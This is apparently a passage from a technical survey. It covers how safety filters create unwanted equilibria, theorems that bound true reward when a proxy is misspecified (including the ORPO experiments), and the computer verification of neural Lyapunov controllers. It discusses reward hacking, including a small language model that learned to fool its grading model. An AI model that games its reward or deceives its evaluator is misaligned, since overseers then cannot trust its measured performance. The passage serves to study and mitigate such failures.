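Reis and colleagues propose letting the controller rotate V. An extra input turns the ellipses about the origin, and a second barrier condition prevents the two gradients from lining up near the obstacle. In simulation, the trajectories that had stalled now reached the origin. The theorem requires a convex barrier function and inputs that can push the state in every direction. V also can't be perfectly round, because rotating it would then change nothing.

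Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, object that this repair only assumes that the enlarged program has a solution. Their own repair mainly addresses a different failure, in which slack alone causes the system to stop away from any obstacle. Consider dx/dt = x + u, with V equal to half the squared distance from the origin and ρ(V) = V. Without control, the system moves away from the origin. The program penalizes both strong inputs and slack, and with weight p on slack it can hold the system still at a distance of √(2/p) from the origin. This distance is 1 for p = 2 and 0.1 for p = 200, and no finite weight reduces it to zero.

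To fix this, Tan and Dimarogonas start from a controller that already satisfies the Lyapunov condition and use the program only to compute a correction to it. Converging then adds nothing to the program's objective. They prove that this removes every unwanted resting point in the interior of the permitted set, and also those on its edge where the input has no immediate effect on h. The kind that traps the robot behind the obstacle remains. With an obstacle of radius 2 centred at (0, 4), their robot can still stall at (0, 6), and they prove that no choice of p changes this.

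In that example, no smooth controller could bring the robot to the target from every starting point. A robot that starts far to the north has to pass the obstacle on the east or on the west. If the controller is smooth, then between the starting points that send the robot east and those that send it west, there must be some from which it passes on neither side and never reaches the target. Tan and Dimarogonas leave open whether a controller that switches or varies with time could do better.

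Reis and Aguiar prove that if V and h are both quadratic then, under a stated algebraic condition, at least one resting point remains on the edge of the obstacle. They therefore look for a V that makes all such points unstable. If the system has no other attractors, such as cycles, it then fails to converge only from a set of starting points with zero area (or volume). Their method covers linear systems and systems that stay still without input and can be pushed in every direction.

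A plain safety filter can also make a system settle in the wrong place, even though it contains no Lyapunov condition. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* gives the exact condition for this when the original controller would always reach the target without the filter. The new resting points all lie on the edge of the permitted set, where the original motion directly opposes the filter's correction and the two cancel.

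Suppose a single bounded, connected obstacle in the plane creates only stable points and saddles (points that attract from some directions and repel in others). There is then always one more saddle than there are stable points, so the total is odd. In the robot example, a filter around the controller u = (−6x₁, −x₂) creates one stable point at the top of the obstacle and two saddles where V peaks along the edge.

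*Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (2024) shows that, for a broad class of barrier functions, choosing a different one for the same permitted set changes neither the resting points nor their stability. Changing the original controller may help. *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (2024) proves that, for elliptical obstacles, if a linear system in the plane has two independent inputs, some controller leaves only a single saddle. In the robot example, u = −x does this. But *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* includes a nonconvex obstacle for which every stabilising controller leaves a stable trap.

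In three dimensions, the system may fail without ever coming to rest. In one example, the obstacle is a sphere of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), and the unfiltered system converges to the origin from everywhere. With the filter, the state can travel forever round a circle on the far side of the sphere. The theory is still incomplete, and *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) calls characterising the stability, boundedness and unwanted resting points of filtered systems a challenging problem.

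### Do constraints only move the specification problem?

All these traps arise even when the permitted set is correct. A sceptic can also object that a designer who can't write down the right reward may not be able to write down the right set either. The certificate would then guarantee only that the system satisfies a different flawed specification.

Keeping a system inside a permitted set can drive it away from its target, even when the set includes the target. Take a vehicle with position x and velocity v, controlled by its acceleration, and require v to be at least x − 1. This rule allows the vehicle to rest at the target, x = 0. A suitable acceleration can always enforce the rule, so h = v − x + 1 is a valid barrier function. But a vehicle at x = 2 must have a velocity of at least 1, which takes it further from the target, where the rule requires an even higher velocity. Under every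 controller that obeys the rule, the vehicle's distance beyond x = 1 grows at least exponentially, without bound.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* proves that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some permitted set with the same defect. In another of the paper's examples, the permitted set limits the vehicle's speed towards the target, and the limit drops to zero along one stretch of the route. No controller can get a vehicle on the far side of that stretch through to the target. In both cases the barrier function is valid but the set is a bad specification, so the objection is correct, though limited.

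The usual reply is that a few forbidden states can be much easier to write down than a full objective. Computer scientists contrast safety with *liveness*, the requirement that a desired situation eventually occurs. Reis and Aguiar trace the idea of safety to 1977 work on program correctness. A designer can state a safety requirement without knowing what the system is for, but must know the goal to state a liveness requirement. In Tan and Dimarogonas's example, a docking spacecraft stays safe by avoiding a collision, but its mission still fails if its orientation is not precise.

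Mistakes in a permitted set can also be less harmful than mistakes in a reward. If the designer of a filter sets a limit at 1 when it should have been 0.9, even the worst policy goes only 0.1 too far. An error in a proxy reward has no such bound, because optimisation amplifies it. A designer who is unsure about a limit can deliberately make the permitted set too small, but every extra forbidden region has an edge where the system might stall.

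The reply is convincing when the harm is visible in a single state, sensors measure that state, and avoiding it still leaves a route to the goal. Collisions, overheating and excessive speed often meet these conditions. The reply is much weaker when the harm is that something never happens. In the highway example, the harm is that the car never merges, even though waiting on the ramp is fine at any particular moment.

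The designer could add waiting time to the state and forbid waits of more than a minute, which expresses the goal missing from the reward as a safety constraint. But this requires the designer to have noticed that waiting matters, and a designer who had noticed could have put it in the reward. Also, in dense traffic there may be no action that both avoids a collision and gets the car off the ramp in time, in which case no barrier function could enforce both limits from that state.

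The reply also fails when nobody measures the harm. The operator of a recommender system can cap watch-time, and a filter can enforce that cap perfectly, but the cap is another proxy for users' well-being.

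## Theorems that bound the true reward when the proxy is wrong

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a new policy stays close enough to a trusted one and scores better on the proxy, it must also do better on the true reward. The operator of the recommender system can't measure well-being directly, but can use the version running today, whose behaviour users tolerate, as the trusted policy. A traffic engineer can use ordinary human driving. The theorem doesn't require anyone to write down the true reward, although one number in it depends on that reward.

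### From correlation to a guaranteed gain

P denotes the proxy reward, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's occupancy measure, and T denotes the true reward normalized in the same way. The correlation r is the average of P × T over that occupancy measure, and the theorem requires r to be positive. If r = 1, P and T are equal wherever the base policy goes, but they can differ by any amount elsewhere.

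The theorem measures distance between policies by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between their occupancy measures. If μ_new and μ_base are the shares of time that the two policies spend on a given state and action, then

χ² = sum of (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

The division makes χ² large when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some situation, and the new policy changes only how much time it spends there. Raising the share to 11% gives a χ² of about 1, raising it to 21% gives about 4, and staying there permanently gives 99. If the new policy enters a situation that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

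Write the *proxy gain* for the new policy's improvement over the base policy in proxy reward, and the *true gain* for its improvement in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let E = P − rT, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the base policy, E has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r².
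2. When the base policy's occupancy measure changes to the new policy's, the average of any quantity shifts by at most √(variance × χ²). This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. The average of E shifts by the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. That difference is therefore at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

For example, if r = 0.8, then √(1 − r²) = 0.6. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² = 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the bound does not guarantee a gain. The true reward may have risen, or it may have fallen by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The bound crosses zero at χ² ≈ 2.78.

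Step 2 also applies to P itself, so the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ². A proxy gain of 1 therefore needs a χ² of at least 1. At that gain, the useful range of χ² is 1 to 2.78 when r = 0.8 but only 1 to 1.10 when r = 0.3, so a weakly correlated proxy leaves almost no room for a guaranteed improvement.

A newer bound gets more out of the same information. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is compatible with a given correlation, and obtain

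true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the example, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8 at χ² = 1, but only from −0.25 to −0.24 at χ² = 4. Both bounds reach zero at χ² = 2.78, so the newer bound can guarantee a larger gain, but only for policies for which the older bound already guarantees some gain.

### What the designer has to know

The correlation r depends on the true reward, so nobody can calculate it from the proxy alone. Overestimating r can make the bound look positive when it is negative. With a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 2, a designer who believes r is 0.8 computes a guaranteed gain of 0.19. If r is really 0.5, the bound is −0.45.

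Many proxies are learned from ratings, and for these the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward can be bounded. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. An error of 20% of the variance would give r ≥ 0.8. The designer only needs accurate ratings of familiar behaviour, which is far easier than anticipating every strange behaviour an optimiser might find. But the ratings have to reflect the true reward. If people rate videos by how entertaining they are and the operator cares about well-being, the bound applies to the proxy's correlation with entertainment rather than with well-being.

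Even when r is known, whether the bound can guarantee an improvement depends on the environment. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one environment in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards but no policy covered by the theorem has a bound above zero, and another in which maximising the bound gives the best possible policy. If the optimisation is exact, the policy with the highest bound never does worse than the base policy, because the base policy's own bound is zero.

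### Why similar actions are not enough

Developers of language models already penalise departures from a trusted policy, but they usually measure them differently. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its answers, and subtract a penalty when the model's action probabilities drift from those of the starting model. They usually measure this drift with the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities.

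In long tasks, a small change in action probabilities can greatly change where a system spends its time. Suppose a system starts in a good state and at each step may slip permanently into a bad one. The chance of a slip is 1% per step under the base policy and 2% under a new policy. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices in the good state is only 0.004, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in the good state falls from 50% to 34%.

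Dividing both slip rates by ten and raising the discount factor to 0.999, so that later steps count for more, reduces the divergence to 0.0004. The share of time in the good state still falls from 50% to 33%. Lengthening the horizon further makes the divergence as small as you like without reducing the harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this type to prove a result for a large family of divergences, including KL and χ², and any penalty that grows with the average divergence per step. For each combination of divergence and penalty, there is an environment with a correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

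This result depends on fixing the penalty before lengthening the horizon. A penalty on the discounted sum of the divergences, instead of their average, would be about 0.13 in both versions of the example. A designer who knows the horizon can therefore compensate for it, but a coefficient tuned on short tasks may be far too weak on long ones.

The problem occurs in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy controls insulin doses and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its action probabilities looked similar to the base policy's. The small differences accumulated, and the patient's glucose settled far outside the healthy range.

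For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, because the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when developers train models over whole conversations or with tools.

KL divergence penalizes large departures from the base policy less heavily than χ² does. If a policy does something 100 times as often as the base policy, KL weighs it by the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, and χ² weighs it by 99. A KL penalty can therefore be too weak to stop a policy from producing nonsense that happens to score well on the proxy.

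### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these ideas on five tasks in which training on the proxy was known to go wrong:

- **Traffic.** This is the on-ramp simulator from the first section, with the same two rewards and a base policy that imitates human driving.
- **Pandemic.** The policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political cost. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used against COVID-19.
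- **Glucose.** The true reward in the diabetes simulator is a standard measure of health risk. The base policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.
- **Chatbot.** A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. The base policy is a small language model fine-tuned on example answers.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot on a grid should water tomatoes, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered. The base policy learned from the true reward and takes a random action 10% of the time.

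An occupancy measure has no simple formula, so the training program estimates the penalty. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action. The discriminator's output approximates the log ratio of the two occupancy measures, and the program uses it to adjust the reward at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

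They ran each setting with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward for the best penalty coefficient. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Task | Proxy, no penalty | Base policy | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
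| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | (equivalent) | – |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy in all five tasks, and one about 25 times worse in traffic. With the occupancy penalty, the trained policy beat the base policy in all five. It achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. Penalising only actions failed to beat the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on the states visited did best, at −10.24, ahead of the χ² penalty.

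In the chatbot task, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the usual KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81), and its results varied less. When another language model compared the answers with those of the base policy, the χ² runs won 52% to 54% of the time, while one of the five KL runs won only 12% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack the "true" reward too, so they did not train a chatbot on it, and both rewards in this task are effectively proxies.

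These results come with an advantage that a real designer would not have. To pick the best coefficient, Laidlaw and colleagues compared true rewards, which Liu and colleagues point out is impossible when the true reward is unknown. The full results for traffic show how much depends on the choice:

| Coefficient | Median true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 |
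| 0.0001 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 |

With a coefficient of 0.00002, the median looks fine, but the standard deviation across seeds was about 30, so some runs must have gone badly wrong. An overly strong penalty does much less harm. The theorem sets the coefficient to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. That standard deviation was 0.0002 in this task, so a designer who did not know the correlation r could have assumed it was zero, used 0.0002, and still beaten the base policy's −2.28. In the pandemic simulator, the same cautious assumption of no correlation gave −12.20, barely distinguishable from the base policy.

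The training program also only approximates the objective in the theorem. To keep training stable, it clips the penalty and drops the top and bottom 1% of values when it estimates χ². The extreme values come from behaviour that is rare under the base policy, where the proxy is least reliable. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never visits, because the discriminator had too little training to detect them. More training reduced the problem.

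Their own method trains a policy against the worst true reward compatible with an assumed correlation r. They report better worst-case returns than ORPO, with comparable true reward. When a run visits states and actions that the base policy never visits, the worst case is arbitrarily bad, so they leave such runs out of the worst-case average and report separately how much time the policy spends there. They found no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. These values are settings of the algorithm, and the actual correlations may be lower.

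### Limiting the state or limiting the departure

A Lyapunov or barrier condition and the correlated-proxy theorem catch different failures, because the condition limits where the state can go and the theorem limits how far a policy can depart from trusted behaviour.

The car stopped on the on-ramp passes a stability check, but human drivers so rarely behave this way that its χ² is very large. The policy that hugged the limit behind the barrier filter also has a very large χ². If the base policy spends 1% of its time near that limit, χ² is about 99, and at r = 0.8 the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds about six standard deviations.

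But the theorem concerns averages. Suppose the base policy crashes in one step out of 10,000, and the new policy crashes twice as often. The extra crashes add only about 0.0001 to χ², so the bound hardly changes. A barrier certificate for the set of crash-free states would rule out all crashes, provided its model was correct. If even one crash is unacceptable, however good the average, the designer needs the certificate.

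A certificate needs a dynamics model and a correct permitted set or target. The theorem needs neither, but it does need a base policy worth staying close to, enough data to compare occupancy measures, and an estimate of the correlation r. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere, but their theorem moves it too, into the choice of base policy and the correlation. The theorem also provides no guarantee for behaviour the base policy never shows, even if that behaviour is good, such as a manoeuvre that would shorten everyone's commute but that no human driver ever attempts.

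### Impossibility results and their assumptions

A proxy that needed no base policy would be better still, but Skalse and colleagues proved that such a proxy is generally unavailable. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem: if the set of available policies contains an open set, then two rewards that are unhackable on the available policies, neither of which ranks all the policies equally, must rank them identically. The open-set condition means that the designer or the training program can adjust the policy slightly in every direction.

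A policy's scaled return is the average reward under its occupancy measure, so each reward function has a fixed uphill direction in the space of occupancy measures. If two rewards have different uphill directions, some small step increases return under one and decreases it under the other.

The assumption about open sets is essential. Suppose the cleaning robot from the first section can choose only between cleaning nothing, cleaning the attic and bedroom, and cleaning all three rooms. The proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks the last two equally and never ranks a worse option above a better one, so it is unhackable on these three options even though it is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected version of Skalse and colleagues' theorem that useful proxies of this kind exist for finite sets of policies, as long as the policies'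 visit counts do not all lie on a line. It also proves a matching impossibility result for learned dynamics models, but reports no such exception for finite sets in that case.

This is consistent with the correlated-proxy theorem, which compares the new policy only with the base policy. With r = 0.8, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the proxy gain is more than 0.6√χ², so the step away from the base policy has to be close to the direction in which the proxy increases fastest. The steps that raise the proxy but lower the true reward all fail to meet this condition.

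*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a theorem whose name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates its result. The theorem considers a family of policies with a single parameter that sets how strongly they optimize the proxy. Under general conditions on the family, and if the true reward is bounded, the true reward either moves in one direction as the parameter increases or changes direction exactly once. Hacking is therefore not inevitable, since the true reward may rise throughout. In practice, the theorem means there is at most one turning point to find, but finding it requires measuring the true reward.

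Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, claims a limit on what a learner can discover from biased feedback. The learner may ask n questions about which of two actions is better. In a fraction α of situations, the answers are biased by an amount ε. Two possible true rewards disagree only in those situations, and acting on the wrong one costs d. Gaikwad's theorem is that, under one of the two rewards, any learner loses on average at least

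(d/4) × e^(−nακ), with κ = 4ε artanh(2ε)

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.17d after 100 questions and 0.004d after 1,000. Because the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows, it does not show that any gap has to remain, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

More seriously, the assumptions can make the answers statistically identical under two different rewards. Suppose action A is better under one reward and action B is better under the other. Under the first reward, the answers favour the better action with probability 0.6. Under the second, the paper has them favour the better action with probability 0.4, so they again favour A with probability 0.6. No number of questions can then distinguish the two rewards.

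Taken literally, the assumptions therefore imply a permanent gap, a stronger conclusion than the theorem's. But they also undermine the paper's positive result, that a learner can close the gap if something flags the biased situations, because a flag shows where the answers are biased but not whether they favour the better action or the worse one. Gaikwad describes the paper as a working draft, and it has placeholders where the experimental figures should be.

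### Bounds that use other information

Several recent results avoid these limits by making extra assumptions about the proxy's errors or by collecting more information. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy itself. Using Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, it proves that the best policy for the repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the base policy.

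*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest proxy reward. As n grows, the program increasingly selects answers that the proxy overrates. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average overrating of the selected answer grows without limit. Making the selection partly random keeps this average below s²/σ, where σ sets the amount of randomness. The randomness also makes the selected answer less likely to beat a typical answer on the proxy. The bound depends on this normal distribution, which the errors from an exploitable bug in a reward model may not follow.

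*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the errors: the proxy's error on a policy at distance D from the base policy is at most e(D), where e never decreases. If training can only reach policies within distance D, the proxy reward exceeds the true reward by at most e(D) for any of them. The bound follows almost immediately from the assumption, and the paper acknowledges that estimating e for a real evaluator is a separate empirical problem. If rewards are bounded, a constant e always exists, but it may be too large to be useful.

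Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do not restrict distance from the base policy at all. They assume that the true reward cannot change faster than some rate L as an answer changes. If two answers are within a distance δ of each other, their true rewards then differ by at most Lδ. When the proxy separates them by more than a larger amount K, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. Let p be the probability that two answers drawn from the policy form such a pair, and let S be the function that converts a difference in reward into a probability of preferring one answer. The proxy's excess error in predicting preferences is then at least

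2 (S(K) − S(Lδ))² × p

If training finishes on a sharp peak of the proxy, the proxy is probably inaccurate there. Ackermann and colleagues penalise steep gradients during training to steer the policy towards flatter regions. In one experiment, a small language model learned to fool the model grading its mathematics, and the gradient grew sharply just as the true reward collapsed. With the penalty, the true reward did not collapse.

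The link between flat regions and few sharp pairs assumes a policy with normally distributed, continuous actions, which language models do not have. The inequality also shows only that a sharp peak implies an inaccurate proxy. The proxy can still be inaccurate in a flat region, and Ackermann and colleagues do not claim that their penalty keeps a policy out of such a region. The car on the ramp may be in one, since creeping forward a little would hardly change the average speed.

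## Computer-checked certificates for neural controllers and their limits in high dimension

For the policy u = −x, one line of algebra proves the decrease condition at every state. A neural network's formula may contain hundreds of weights, and the condition may fail only in a small region of the state space that no test run visits. Researchers therefore use a program to prove the condition, and train the policy and the certificate together until the proof succeeds.

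### Training against counterexamples

The usual procedure, counterexample-guided synthesis, is a loop:

1. Train a policy and a function V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V does not fall fast enough.
2. Search the region for a state that breaks the decrease condition.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training set and return to step 1.
4. If it finds none, run a verifier over the whole region.

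Fixing one counterexample may create another, as in the earlier system with a cubic term, x′ = x + 0.1(u + x³), on the interval from −2 to 2. Under the policy u = −kx, where training chooses k, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1k + 0.1x². With V = x² and κ = 0.19, the size of this multiplier must not exceed 0.9. At k = 1, the search finds the counterexample x = 2, where the multiplier is 1.3. If training then raises k to 20, the multiplier at x = 2 becomes −0.6, but the search finds a new counterexample at x = 0.1, where the multiplier is −0.999 and V barely falls. Any k from 5 to 19 works on the whole interval, but training can take several rounds to reach that range.

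Both *Neural Lyapunov Control* and Dai and colleagues ran a full verifier inside this loop, which is slow. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used a faster search that starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation fastest. Failing to find a violation this way doesn't prove that none exists, but the search was good enough to guide training, so they needed the verifier only afterwards.

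The penalty on V also has a degenerate solution. The decrease condition applies only where V is below the level that defines the certified set, so training can satisfy it by making V large almost everywhere, which leaves the set nearly empty. Yang and colleagues therefore pick states that they want in the set and penalise V for being too high there. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty whenever too few randomly drawn states fall inside the set.

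None of these training objectives includes a task reward. The policy learns to reach the target from as many states as possible, so any misspecification by the designer would be in the target.

### How a verifier covers every state

A verifier must determine whether any state in the region violates the condition. The three main methods differ in how they rule out violations at infinitely many states at once.

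A *satisfiability solver* checks the condition as a logical formula over real numbers. The solver in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, dReal, divides the region into boxes, computes the range of each expression on each box, and discards the boxes where no violation is possible. If no boxes remain, the condition holds throughout the region. The method accepts sines, exponentials and most other functions that occur in a dynamics model. But Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, point out that dReal uses only the ranges of functions, not their slopes, and cannot run on graphics processors. According to Yang and colleagues, *Neural Lyapunov Control* had trouble with more than two state variables.

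*Mixed-integer programming* exploits the structure of common networks. Many neurons compute max(z, 0), a function called ReLU, which is either off or passes its input through. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number m, a variable b that must be 0 or 1 can represent the switch, and the neuron's output y then has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ mb, y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

With b = 1 these inequalities force y = z, and with b = 0 they force y = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so a standard solver can compute the largest violation in the region. If that violation is zero or less, the certificate is valid.

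The difficulty is the number of switches. In Yang and colleagues' pendulum example, the controller has 32 neurons and V has 40. The decrease condition evaluates V at the present and next states, so there are 112 switches and about 5 × 10³³ combinations. Solvers can discard most of these in bulk, but the computation still grows quickly with the number of switches. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear, so Dai and colleagues replaced their simulated machines with fitted networks.

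*Bound propagation* avoids the switches. For each operation in the network, the program finds one straight line above it and another below it over the current box. It combines these lines, layer by layer, into a bound on the final output. If the bound is too loose to be conclusive, the program splits the box and tries again on each part, a strategy called *branch-and-bound*.

The cubic system with u = −x shows why the lines help. For positive x, the state moves towards the target by x − x′ = 0.1x − 0.1x³ in one step. To prove that this difference is positive for every x from 0.2 to 0.8, the program could bound the two terms separately. The first is at least 0.02 and the second is at most 0.0512, which only proves that the difference is at least −0.0312. The bound is poor because it combines the first term at x = 0.2 with the second at x = 0.8.

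Splitting the interval reduces this problem. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the same calculation gives at least 0.0075, which is enough. Between 0.5 and 0.8, it gives −0.0012, so the program splits that part again at 0.65, and both halves pass.

With a straight-line bound, the interval does not need to be split. Between 0.2 and 0.8, x³ never exceeds 0.84x − 0.16, the line through its two endpoints. The difference is therefore at least 0.016x + 0.016, which is at least 0.0192 on this interval, and 0.0192 is also the exact minimum of the difference.

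Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation program that some of them had helped develop. It already worked on large computer-vision networks and can process many boxes at once on a graphics processor. They adapted it to split boxes at the target, where the margin shrinks to zero and even a slightly loose bound fails. In the cubic example, no line through 0 stays above x³ on the whole interval from −h to h, so any linear upper bound is loose at 0, where the margin is zero. If the interval is split at 0, the line h²x stays above x³ from 0 to h and is exact at 0.

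### Checking only the states that matter

Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box and then took the largest set V ≤ c that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues check a weaker condition. At every state in the box, one of these must hold:

- V is at least ρ, the level that defines the certified set.
- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is still in the box.

For the cubic system with u = −x, the old condition fails on the box from −2 to 2 because V rises at x = 1.5. With ρ = 0.8, only states less than 0.894 from the target have to satisfy the second requirement. V falls by at least 3.9% per step at those states, so the new condition holds throughout the box.

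The certified set can now also reach the edges of the box. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two copies of x′ = 0.9x, V equal to the squared distance from the target, and a box from −1 to 1 in each direction. The old method certifies a disc of radius 1 (area 3.14), while the new one certifies the whole square (area 4). The gap widens with more variables, because a ball fills 79% of its enclosing box in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight.

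For a planar quadrotor (a simulated drone that moves only in a vertical plane), the gradient search always found new counterexamples under the old condition. With the new condition, Yang and colleagues verified a controller for it in 1.1 hours and one for a pendulum in 33 seconds. Their hardest case took 8.9 hours. It was a quadrotor that had to hold its height using lidar measurements of the distance to the ground along six rays.

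The lidar quadrotor has eight state variables. Four are its height, its tilt and their rates of change, and the other four are the errors in its estimates of these quantities. The errors must be included because the controller acts on the estimates. According to Yang and colleagues, the largest system that previously had a sound verification of this kind had four variables. The networks are very small. The quadrotor's controller and the network that estimates its state have 16 neurons each, and V is a quadratic function.

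### The frontier in 2026

Shi and colleagues have since cut these times by changing the training. A network can satisfy the condition at every state and still be hard to verify, because the linear bounds are loose. They train on boxes of states instead of single states, and penalise the verifier's bound on the worst violation in each box. During training, they split any box that fails. By the end of training, at least 94% of the boxes pass without further splitting, and the verifier starts from the list of boxes instead of the whole region.

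The 2026 version of their paper compares the results with those of Yang and colleagues:

| System | State variables | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, Shi and colleagues | Boxes visited in the newer proof | Volume of newer certified set, relative to older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 12 | 2.1 times |
| Pendulum, only angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 134,187 | 2.0 times |
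| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 17,940 | – |
| Planar take-off and landing drone | 6 | – | 16 s | 41 million | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 154 million | 17 times |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 2.7 billion | 164 times |

Some of the saved work moves into training. Training for the lidar quadrotor took 2 hours instead of 7.5 minutes, though the total still fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8. For the six-variable quadrotor, the total rose from 1.24 hours to 1.51. Without the list of boxes from training, the verifier had not finished the lidar quadrotor after 12 hours.

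The 164-fold gain in volume is equivalent to making the set only about 1.9 times as wide in every direction, because volume in eight dimensions is a product of eight widths. The box in this example allows the drone to be at most 10 centimetres from its intended height and tilted by at most 36 degrees, and the new certified set fills about 0.1% of that box. The set covers small disturbances to a drone that is already flying nearly as intended.

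The number of variables has not risen. Shi and colleagues' largest system is the lidar quadrotor from 2024, with controllers that still have eight neurons per hidden layer, and they list low dimension as a limitation. Wei and colleagues add robustness to disturbances and report results for six simulated systems, including a cart-pole, a planar quadrotor and a robot arm.

### Why more variables cost so much

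A verifier that needs ten cells along each axis needs 100 cells for two state variables, a million for six and 100 million for eight. Branch-and-bound needs fewer where the condition is easy to verify, because it leaves large boxes whole, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The 2.7 billion boxes for the lidar quadrotor are about as many as a uniform grid would have with 15 cells per axis.

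A quadrotor that flies freely in three dimensions has 12 state variables, even if its state is measured exactly. Dividing each axis into 15 cells gives about 130 trillion boxes, and at Shi and colleagues' speed the proof would take more than four years. This is a crude extrapolation, since better training or tighter bounds could reduce the number of cells per axis. Walking robots have many more than 12 state variables.

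Factors other than dimension can also make verification harder. Shi and colleagues needed 12 boxes to verify their pendulum when its motor was strong, and 14,196 when the motor was barely strong enough to hold the pendulum sideways.

Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of boxes that their own verifier may have to examine. For a function that changes by at most K per unit of distance, on a box with n sides of length 1, the limit is proportional to

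(K√n / δ)ⁿ

Here δ is the accuracy to which the program must find the function's minimum. With K = 1 and δ = 0.1, the expression is 200 for two variables, 216 million for six and 410 billion for eight.

Splitting on neurons instead of states doesn't escape the problem, because finding the maximum of a ReLU network is *NP-hard*. Nobody knows a method for problems in this class that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A short construction proves it. Take a logic puzzle made of m clauses such as "A or B or not C", which is a standard NP-hard problem, and let each variable be a number from 0 to 1. A small ReLU network can compute two kinds of quantity:

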